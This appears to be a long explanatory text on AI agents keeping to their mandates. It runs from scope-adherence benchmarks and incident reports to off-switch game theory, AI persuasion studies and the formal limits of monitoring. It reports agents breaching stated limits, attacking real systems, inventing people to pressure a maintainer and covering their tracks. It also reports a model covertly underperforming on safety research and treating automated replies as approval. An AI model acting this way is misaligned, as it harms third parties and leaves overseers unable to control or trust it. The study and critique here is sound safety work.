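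A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. In 97 of 100 runs, a human annotator who had not seen its verdicts agreed with it about whether a breach had occurred. If the researchers' lists missed some breaches, the true rate would be higher than the measured one. But the tasks are based on known failures, so they are probably harder for an agent than typical work.

### Tasks with no permitted route

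*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks from penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its computer systems and find the weaknesses. The client states which parts are off limits, and a tester who breaks these limits may commit a crime. Each task is to find a secret code that the agent can obtain only by breaking the limits. The agent should try what the client allows and then stop without the code.

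In one task, the agent receives an ordinary analyst's login at a fictional company's helpdesk. The client wants to know whether this account can read a code in a restricted ticket, and tells the agent not to change who owns any ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket, but the system refuses. If it looks further, it finds a function that would let the analyst take over the ticket and read it. When the researchers set no limits, Sonnet 4.6 tried the ordinary routes, failed and used the function. In some runs with the ownership limit, agents found the function and stopped without using it.

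Eight models attempted every task three times without limits and six times with them. Scope adherence, the main measure, is the share of limited runs in which the agent commits no breach, and it ranged from 34.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7 per cent for Trinity Large Thinking. Adherence did not consistently rise or fall with ability. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the tasks without limits than Sonnet 4.6 (81.1 against 71.1 per cent) and also kept to the limits far more often, in 70.0 per cent of limited runs. Trinity solved only 12.2 per cent of the tasks without limits, so its high adherence may partly reflect inability. The researchers still counted breaches in 24 of its 180 limited runs.

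Two checks decide whether a breach occurred. An agent that hands in the code must have exceeded its limits, which proved a breach in 227 of the 1,440 limited runs. For the other runs, a language model read the full record of the agent's actions and found 331 more breaches, including 46 in which the agent obtained the code but never handed it in. The total was 558 runs, or 39 per cent, and an overseer who looked only at results would have missed most of them. The researchers often saw agents exceed their limits, recognise that they had done so, and then look for a permitted solution until they ran out of steps.

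The judge flags too much. An expert reviewed 100 runs in which the agent had not handed in the code, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed no breach, but 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged were within bounds. Caldwell and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula for the true breach rate:

R = m + (1 − m) × (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Here m is the share of runs in which the code proves a breach, and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flags. The share of real breaches that the judge catches is r, and the share of runs without a breach that it clears is s. For Sonnet 4.6, m = 0.322, q = 0.492, r = 1 and s = 0.905. This gives a corrected breach rate of R ≈ 0.62, so adherence rises from 34 to 38 per cent. The correction raises Trinity's adherence to 95.6 per cent and changes the overall results little.

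The researchers also wrote each limit in two ways, as a casual message and as a formal list of rules. Across all models, the breach rates for the two wordings differed by less than half a percentage point. Opus 4.8 breached its limits 11 points more often under the casual wording, but with only 30 tasks, a difference of that size for a single model could easily be chance.

### How much a stated limit helps

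Qu and colleagues nearly eliminated overstepping by stating the limit. Caldwell and colleagues also stated it, in all 1,440 limited runs, yet some models broke it more often than not. The most likely explanation is the difference in tasks. A coding agent can obey a stated limit and still tidy the folder, but the helpdesk agent has to give up the one thing the client asked it to find.

A stated limit still has some effect on such a task. Opus 4.8 handed in the code in 81.1 per cent of runs without limits and 9.4 per cent with them. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 71.1 to 32.2 per cent. But neither group ran the same tasks with and without a permitted route, so the explanation rests on comparing different studies with different models. Caldwell and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on what agents would do if a permitted route existed, and they plan to add tasks that have one.

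The city council should therefore check that its system can do the job within the mandate. Suppose each survey interview costs 10 euros. An estimate with a margin of error of two percentage points needs about 2,400 interviews, or 24,000 euros, which fits the budget of 50,000. A margin of one point needs about 9,600 interviews, or 96,000 euros, which is over budget. If the council insisted on the one-point margin, it would unintentionally create a task like those in *ScopeBench*.

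Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, only partly fit this explanation. In September 2026 it published tests in which an agent could attack simulated software outside the scope of its task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the behaviour fell substantially when AISI then told Astra that everything not listed was out of scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

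Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. Asking can hardly restrain an agent if nobody reads the request, and here an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the simulated user turned down every forbidden proposal.

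The same two models rank in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test, which the company built after one of the incidents described below. OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's rate on another test was 29 per cent, so neither result shows how the model behaves in general.

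### Incidents outside the benchmarks

AISI had observed real cases two months before it published its simulations. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, took the other two in a single run.

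In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this sustained effort. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and "10 in 122" is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do this.

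AISI names several contributing causes. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. The instructions listed the networks to attack and some systems to leave alone but, as OpenAI (2026) notes in its own account, didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. *ScopeBench* creates this situation on purpose, and it probably made the behaviour more likely. It can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

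Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The set-up explains how they were able to, but it explains less well why the other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs. Weaker models may, however, have thought of fewer ways to try. The gap in the instructions also doesn't make the conduct authorised, because an exercise on a simulated network may require downloading a tool but doesn't require deceiving strangers.

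Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, the agent accessed public and non-public files.

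In a less dramatic case, Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. OpenAI believes the model thought the site was part of the simulation, which would make this a breach by mistake, like the council's miscounted invoices.

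METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, collects incidents of a narrower kind, in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's list, had 44 cases by June 2026. Of these, 25 combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, 24 from public documents (21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models) and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. Developers that publish more will appear more often, so the list can't be used to rank companies. METR also found more than 100 solutions that cheated in its own tests, but included only the most interesting.

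### Doing less than the task requires

All three benchmarks count forbidden actions, so an agent that quietly does too little can pass them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done this in AI safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, staff noticed in August that Astra kept adding needless preconditions, abandoning solutions that worked and claiming obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by AI models, then progressed quickly after switching to a different model.

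OpenAI tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair used the same code, but had different names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. The researchers scored the results against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items when the task was described as safety research and 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities work, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. This design helps to distinguish an unwilling system from an incapable one, because the capabilities version shows what the model can do with the same code.

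Most of the gap came from runs in which Astra did not openly refuse. Leaving out the open refusals reduced it only from 6 points to 5. When the researchers left out every run in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a passing ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Doubt was therefore associated with poor work, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and grew to 6 points as that stage continued. OpenAI has not identified the exact cause.

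Astra may well have had good reasons to hesitate over some of these tasks. In one experiment, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring, and Astra withheld a code fix that would have helped. But it did not tell the researchers, who could then have blamed their method for a failure caused by the missing fix.

### Frequency, motive and unnoticed breaches

Benchmark rates are poor estimates of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because researchers built the tasks to provoke overstepping. Figures from everyday work are scarce. According to IT之家, OpenAI examined its own staff's use of Astra and found that the model explicitly decided to help less without saying so in 0.25 per cent of safety-related tasks and 0.11 per cent of ordinary research tasks. These rates are far below the benchmark rates, but they cover only one kind of breach at one company, and only cases where the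 model wrote its decision down.

Rates of this size still matter for a system that performs many tasks. If the council's system carries out 200 tasks a month, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 91 per cent.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which AISI calls the main limitation of its simulations. The AI news publication Transformer reports that Astra mentions much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be under evaluation, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this greatly reduced the value of its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but adds that an absence of observed failures does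 not establish reliability across settings.

A breach rate also doesn't distinguish a model that mistook a real website for a simulated one from an agent that knew what it was doing. Investigators can sometimes tell such cases apart by returning a model to the moment of decision and changing the information it has. AISI did this with Mythos 5 after the July incident. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower its rate of attack. The model often agreed that an attack would do harm and then went ahead, or wrongly reasoned that the target was simulated. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes similar replays by Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs and three other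 models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake about the facts, but they don't establish any motive beyond completing the task. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra's poor work on safety research was strategic and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, but it can't rule out motives that never appear in the model's written reasoning.

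Every count leaves out breaches that nobody noticed. AISI had no monitor watching its exercise, and discovered its incident when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. It has since gone back over about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. After Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This is good evidence that those transcripts don't contain many more intrusions of the same kind, but weaker evidence about subtler breaches. For example, thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not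 flag Astra's poor work on safety research as misconduct.

METR observes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue, since no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But an agent that had done so would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

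## Systems that interpret their own mandate

A coding agent that deletes the wrong files can claim that it misread the request. A system that models what people believe and want can also claim that its principals would have approved. This defence, predicted consent, would be somewhat credible coming from the council's system, because its job is to estimate what people want and it may well do this better than anyone at the town hall.

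Suppose the system has spent its 50,000 euros by October. Its model of the councillors gives a 97 per cent chance that they would rather pay another 4,000 euros than vote on a poor estimate, so it orders one more survey without asking. The argument that it has kept to its mandate goes like this:

1. The mandate exists to serve the principals' preferences.
2. The system predicts those preferences better than any official does.
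3. Whoever best predicts the preferences that a mandate serves may act on the prediction.
4. So the system stays within its mandate when it acts on its prediction.

People who make this argument usually leave the third premise unstated, and it is the weakest of the three.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is unclear about who the system's principals are. The system's expertise is mostly about residents, but only the council can change the mandate. If residents would want a step, the system has a good reason to propose it to the council, but that does not authorize the system to take it.

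The limits serve more than the council's current preferences. A spending cap holds the councillors in October to what they decided in January, when no interesting survey was on offer. The system may correctly predict that they would now like to spend more, but the cap was meant to guard against that temptation.

Even if the second premise is true, it may not be enough. Suppose that in a year the system considers 1,000 steps outside its mandate, of which the council would approve 50, and that it predicts the council's answer correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. It will predict approval for about 47 of the 50 acceptable steps and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of the other 950, which is also about 47. If it acts on these predictions, about half of the steps it takes will be ones the council would have refused. An official who guessed right 80 per cent of the time would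 do much worse by acting on those guesses, but officials can ask the council instead.

The system's record in predicting survey answers is also weak evidence of how well it predicts consent. A forecast of opinion on trams can be checked against a later survey, but nobody can cleanly check a forecast that the council would have agreed to overspend, because the councillors aren't asked until the money has been spent.

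Even perfect predictions might not give an AI system the authority to decide. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, because knowing what ought to happen leaves open who ought to decide. His target is an old argument against democracy, which *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out in steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats reply that there are no true answers, or that ordinary people know them as well as anyone. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the step from knowing to ruling. His objection therefore applies even if the system does know more than everyone else.

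Estlund's reason is that people can reasonably doubt a claim to expertise. He argued in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006) that if some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, nobody can expect all citizens to accept economists' authority on that ground. The economist Bryan Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best seems a better justification for ruling than being in the majority. He also suspected that Estlund's test of whether a claim to authority is generally acceptable came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

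Caplan may be right about that, but it doesn't entitle the system to widen its own mandate. He and Estlund were arguing about who should hold authority in the first place. Here the council already holds it, and the system has only what the council gave it. If superior knowledge justifies authority, that is a reason for the council to widen the mandate.

A better candidate for the missing principle is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can apply this test only if they can assess the authority's record, which is difficult when the authority is much more capable than they are.

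A system can properly use predictions of what the council would want to work out its implied authority, and one that predicts the council well can fill gaps in the mandate well. It may not use those predictions to overrule the budget, because the council has already decided the budget, and even an accurate prediction of a different decision doesn't have the authority of one.

### When the public prefers no single plan

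Predicted consent also assumes that there is an answer to predict. Suppose the council has three plans for a street: a tram line (A), bus lanes (B) or no change (C). Three groups of equal size rank them differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | A | B | C |
| Shopkeepers | B | C | A |
| Cyclists | C | A | B |

Commuters and cyclists prefer the tram to bus lanes, commuters and shopkeepers prefer bus lanes to no change, and shopkeepers and cyclists prefer no change to the tram. Each of these majorities is two-thirds of the city, and their preferences form a cycle, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever plan the system picks as the one "the public prefers", two-thirds of the public would rather have one particular alternative.

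A system that knew every resident's ranking would be no better off, but it could pick the winner by choosing the order of the questions. If it asks about A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

The circle remains when the groups differ in size. With 40 per cent commuters, 35 per cent shopkeepers and 25 per cent cyclists, the majorities are 65, 75 and 60 per cent. If only first choices count, the tram wins. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, bus lanes win with 110 points, against 105 for the tram and 85 for no change. Both methods are respectable, and the residents' opinions don't settle which one to use, so choosing between them is a political decision.

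Cycles are uncommon. If every voter ranked three options at random, about 9 per cent of large electorates would contain one, and real opinions are more orderly. When the options lie along a single scale, such as spending 10, 20 or 30 million euros, and everyone prefers options nearer to their own ideal, no cycle can arise and the middle voter's choice beats every other. So the council's system will often find a clear majority, but it can't assume that a standing instruction to do "what the public prefers" always picks out an option. When it finds a cycle, clause (e) requires it to report all three majorities, and the choice goes back to the council.

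The same difficulty affects predictions about the council, which has many members. Majorities of councillors may prefer a bigger survey to a smaller one, the smaller one to none, and none to the bigger one. Whether the council would have approved a particular survey then depends on which motion it would have voted on first.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known formal treatment of when a system should defer to people, uses the same idea that human approval is evidence about human preferences. A system with a fixed goal ordinarily has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper asked what would change if the system aimed to do what a human wants but was unsure what that was.

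In the game, the system moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the system off. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the system has only a belief about it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the system waits, a human who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The system therefore does better by keeping its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to obey.

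Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the system might hold. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The advantage shrinks as the system grows more certain, and a human who makes mistakes can reverse it:

| Chance that the action is good | Human error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
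|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.70 | 5% | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In the last row the human wrongly blocks a good action 5 per cent of the time, which costs more than her rare useful veto saves, so the system stops deferring. With p for the chance that the action is good and e for the human's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better only if

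e < 1 − p.

The system defers as long as the human errs less often than the system would by acting on its own. This condition fails when less capable people oversee a capable system.

Higher stakes help somewhat. If a good action still brings +10 but a bad one brings −L, a system that is 99 per cent sure its action is good defers to a human with a 5 per cent error rate once L exceeds about 52. But L is the system's estimate of the damage, and a system that is wrong about what people want may also be wrong about how much they would mind.

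Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the problem of human error openly. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. They also warn against simply making systems less certain, because a system that doubts everything does little useful work. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the incentive to defer is

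Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action, E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the system's best guess. The first term is what the system gains from her knowledge, and it shrinks as better prediction lowers σ². The second term is what the system would lose if her interventions were random.

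The paper names another limitation, which matters a great deal for the council. In the game, the human's decision is the system's only source of information about what she wants. A system with other sources might disable the switch, learn her preferences elsewhere, then decide for itself. The council's system has other sources by design, including surveys, records and years of council minutes. The more it learns from them, the less it needs to learn from the council's decisions.

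### Carey's criticism and the replies

The incentive to defer also depends on the system's beliefs being sound, as *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; cited in later work as 2018) shows. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a system learns a person's goals by observing and interacting with them.

Carey's system chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path. The risky path is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's values. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system score the −50 outcome as +54. A system with this error takes the risky path whatever the human orders. In 5 per cent of cases the error is present and the risky path is worth −50, which contributes an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected result is negative whatever she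 does.

An off switch makes no difference if the system is allowed to decide whether to obey it. The faulty system treats an order to shut down as information about which values the human has. Since it believes the risky path is good under either set of values, this information gives it no reason to stop.

Hard-coding the response to the switch helps. The human can order the safe path first and a shutdown second. A sound system earns 1, a faulty one stops at 0, and the average is 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, it takes that route. Rewarding the system for shutting down makes sound systems shut down too. A reward that exactly offsets what the system would lose works only while avoiding the switch leaves the system worse off, and fails if avoiding it brings even a slight gain.

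Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to verify and should work even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold if the designers have made no relevant mistake, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made one.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of deference. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether conditional obedience is a strength of the approach, as Smitha Milli and her co-authors thought, or a flaw, as Carey did. People give bad orders, and a system that understands people well can sometimes serve them better by not complying. Milli's group also proposed a safeguard in which the system obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicted the human's orders, and acts independently only if it did. Carey replies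 with the example of a system that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one. It observes the human choosing "the same" action every time, scores its predictions as perfect, and then performs the worse action indefinitely.

Later papers state more exactly what deference requires. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system respects shutdown under four conditions. Two of these are that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the system knows what the human has observed. The latter fails whenever councillors know something the system doesn't, such as the promise to leave a neighbourhood in peace. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a system must be uncertain to leave its off-switch alone, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is enough.

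Carey's argument is stronger where the aim is verification. An overseer may be able to check a small module that obeys a stop command, but can't check every belief a system holds about human values. A firm rule also sacrifices little. In the last row of the table above, a system that always defers loses 0.4 per action if it is right 99 per cent of the time, but gains 2.5 if it is overconfident and right only 70 per cent of the time. The firm rule is therefore better on average if there is more than about a 14 per cent chance that a system claiming to be right 99 per cent of the time is right only 70 per cent of the time. Milli's argument is stronger where asking is slow and delay is dangerous, but a survey that takes three weeks can usually wait a day for an answer.

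### Who decides where the limits are

A system that defers to its overseers about its actions could still claim the final authority to decide what its mandate means. German lawyers call the power to decide the extent of one's own powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, roughly "competence over competence". Courts in Europe have argued for decades about who holds this power, most sharply over the European Central Bank (ECB).

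The European Central Bank's (ECB's) mandate covers monetary policy, while economic policy belongs mainly to the member states. In 2015 the bank began buying government bonds on a large scale, and German citizens complained that it had exceeded its mandate. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2018 that the programme was within the bank's powers. On 5 May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling. It held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects. It also held that the European court had reviewed the programme so leniently that its judgment went beyond its own powers. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB supplied a proper justification within three months.

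Each court had a serious argument. The German judges hold that the member states gave the Union only specific powers, so the Union's institutions can't have the final say on the limits of those powers. The Court of Justice holds that it alone may declare an act of a Union institution invalid, because otherwise the same act could be lawful in one country and void in another. Neither court changed its position. The ECB released documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government affirmed the primacy of Union law.

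The council's system is in a much weaker position than either court because no treaty or constitution gives it an independent right to interpret its mandate, so the council has the final say. The case is more useful for what it shows about reviewers. The German court objected to a delegate judging its own limits, and almost as strongly to an outside reviewer that accepted the delegate's account too readily. An official who signs whatever interpretation the system offers would be making the same mistake as that reviewer.

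Commercial arbitration offers a workable compromise. Arbitrators, the private judges whom companies appoint to settle disputes, can usually rule first on whether a dispute falls within their authority, and a court can review that ruling. In *First Options of Chicago v. Kaplan* (1995), the US Supreme Court added that courts should not assume the parties gave arbitrators the power to settle that question unless there is clear and unmistakable evidence that they did. By analogy, the system may form a provisional view of an unclear clause to continue work it can undo, but it must report that view, and the council can overturn it even if the mandate doesn't say who decides.

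The harder problem is whether the council would reach its own interpretation. In the October 2026 study *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a data set with an AI agent and recommend whether to extend or end a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that choice, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

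Most of them were unaware of how far they had followed the agent, or at least didn't mention it. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's talking points and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

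Both options were defensible, so the analysts may have seen little reason to resist, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad one. But unclear clauses in a mandate often have more than one defensible reading. If an official asks the system whether "surveys" in clause (a) includes the cost of translation, either answer is reasonable, and the official will probably adopt whichever one the system gives. The council would do better to have someone write down an interpretation before hearing the system's.

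### Shifting the opinions it reports

A system could also make its predictions of consent come true by changing what people think. Clause (d) forbids this, and the 2026 experiments leave little doubt that current systems can change people's views.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human,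 depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

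*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. In the study, 3,160 people had a chatbot for eight weeks. Some had one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no sign in real politics of the effects one would expect from the studies.

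That is less reassuring about the council's system than about chatbots in general. The main obstacle to persuasion outside the laboratory is getting people to spend a quarter of an hour on the subject, and a resident who agrees to an interview about the transport plan has already done so. Neither experiment covers this case exactly, because the interview presents the resident with the topic, as an open debate does, but the resident doesn't expect an argument.

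The damage the system could do depends on how many people it talks to. Suppose it interviews 2,400 of 200,000 adults and raises their agreement with the plan by 13 points, about the effect in the first experiment. The city's average agreement rises by only 0.16 points. But if the system asks for the final rating at the end of the interview, the figure it reports to the council is 13 points too high.

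Suppose the council turns the interview into a public consultation and half the city takes part. Average agreement rises by 6.5 points, which could easily decide a close vote the following week, but the rise would not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The council could then be building a tram line because of a majority that had existed for a few weeks.

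Telling respondents what the system is trying to do offers some protection. In an experiment with 60 policy proposals, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions before the conversation reduced its influence on all of them, while a simple label did little. The council could publish its system's instructions in the same way. This would expose an official who had told the system to promote the plan, but not a system that had learned to favour the plan without being told to, because its published instructions would be neutral.

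## Which limits can be verified

The council can add up invoices to check its system's spending, but that would not show whether the system had tried to change residents' opinions. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied which kinds of rules a checker can confirm or enforce, and their results account for much of the difference in how well the council can check each clause.

"Verification" can mean proving before a system runs that its design cannot break a rule, monitoring its actions as it runs, or auditing a sample of them afterwards to estimate how often it broke the rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each activity has its own blind spot. Someone inspecting code before deployment has no behaviour to look at. A monitor sees only the actions that pass through it. An auditor can combine records from many places but can't recover what nobody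 recorded. If the log of the council's system lists every data query but not the source, nobody can tell from the log whether the system kept to clause (b).

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule that forbids some "bad thing". In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider require that the bad thing be observable within a finite time and that nothing that happens later can undo it. The council's spending limit of 50,000 euros is a safety property because a particular payment would take the total past the limit, and saving money afterwards wouldn't undo the breach.

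A liveness property requires a "good thing" to happen eventually, such as a reply to every resident who complains. However long a resident has waited, the system could still reply later, so no finite record proves a breach. Any rule that applies to single runs of a system combines a safety property and a liveness property.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches a program and halts it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite step. The monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far. If a required event has not happened yet, letting the program continue may never produce it, and halting the program ensures that it never happens. In Schneider's example, an online seller must deliver once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing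 anything else first, but it can't make the seller deliver.

Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. A rule that no user may wait more than sixty seconds for a resource is a safety property, because it is definitely broken once a wait passes sixty seconds. But halting the program can't prevent the breach, because time keeps passing while the user waits. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it.

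Limits are harder to enforce on AI agents because agents often take irreversible actions and because some rules depend on what a text means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that allow or block each tool call before it runs. A gate can enforce a safety property without blocking permitted work if, and only if, it can work out from the record which actions the rule still allows. A daily cap on transfers to any one recipient meets this condition because the gate only has to keep a running total for each recipient. A ban on emailing personal data to outsiders is harder to enforce because it requires judging whether an email contains personal data. If a language model makes that judgment, its mistakes will cause the gate to allow forbidden emails or block permitted ones.

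Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that, for programs that may run for ever, observation eventually confirms every breach of a prohibition, but no method of checking evidence can confirm compliance in every program that complies. The council's budget limit is easier to verify because it covers only one year. On 31 December, a complete record of payments shows whether the system stayed within it.

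### Rules about several runs at once

Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for a rule about all of a system's possible runs taken together. Let T be the set of runs that a system could produce. An ordinary property P is the set of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so each run passes or fails by itself. A hyperproperty H is a collection of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Whether one run is acceptable can then depend on the others.

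Their main example is noninterference, a confidentiality rule that forbids the actions of users with access to secrets from affecting what ordinary users see. A single run can't show whether the rule holds, because ordinary users must see the same thing even if those actions had been different. A limit on the average response time across all runs is another hyperproperty. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about what a system's users can know and how robust the system is.

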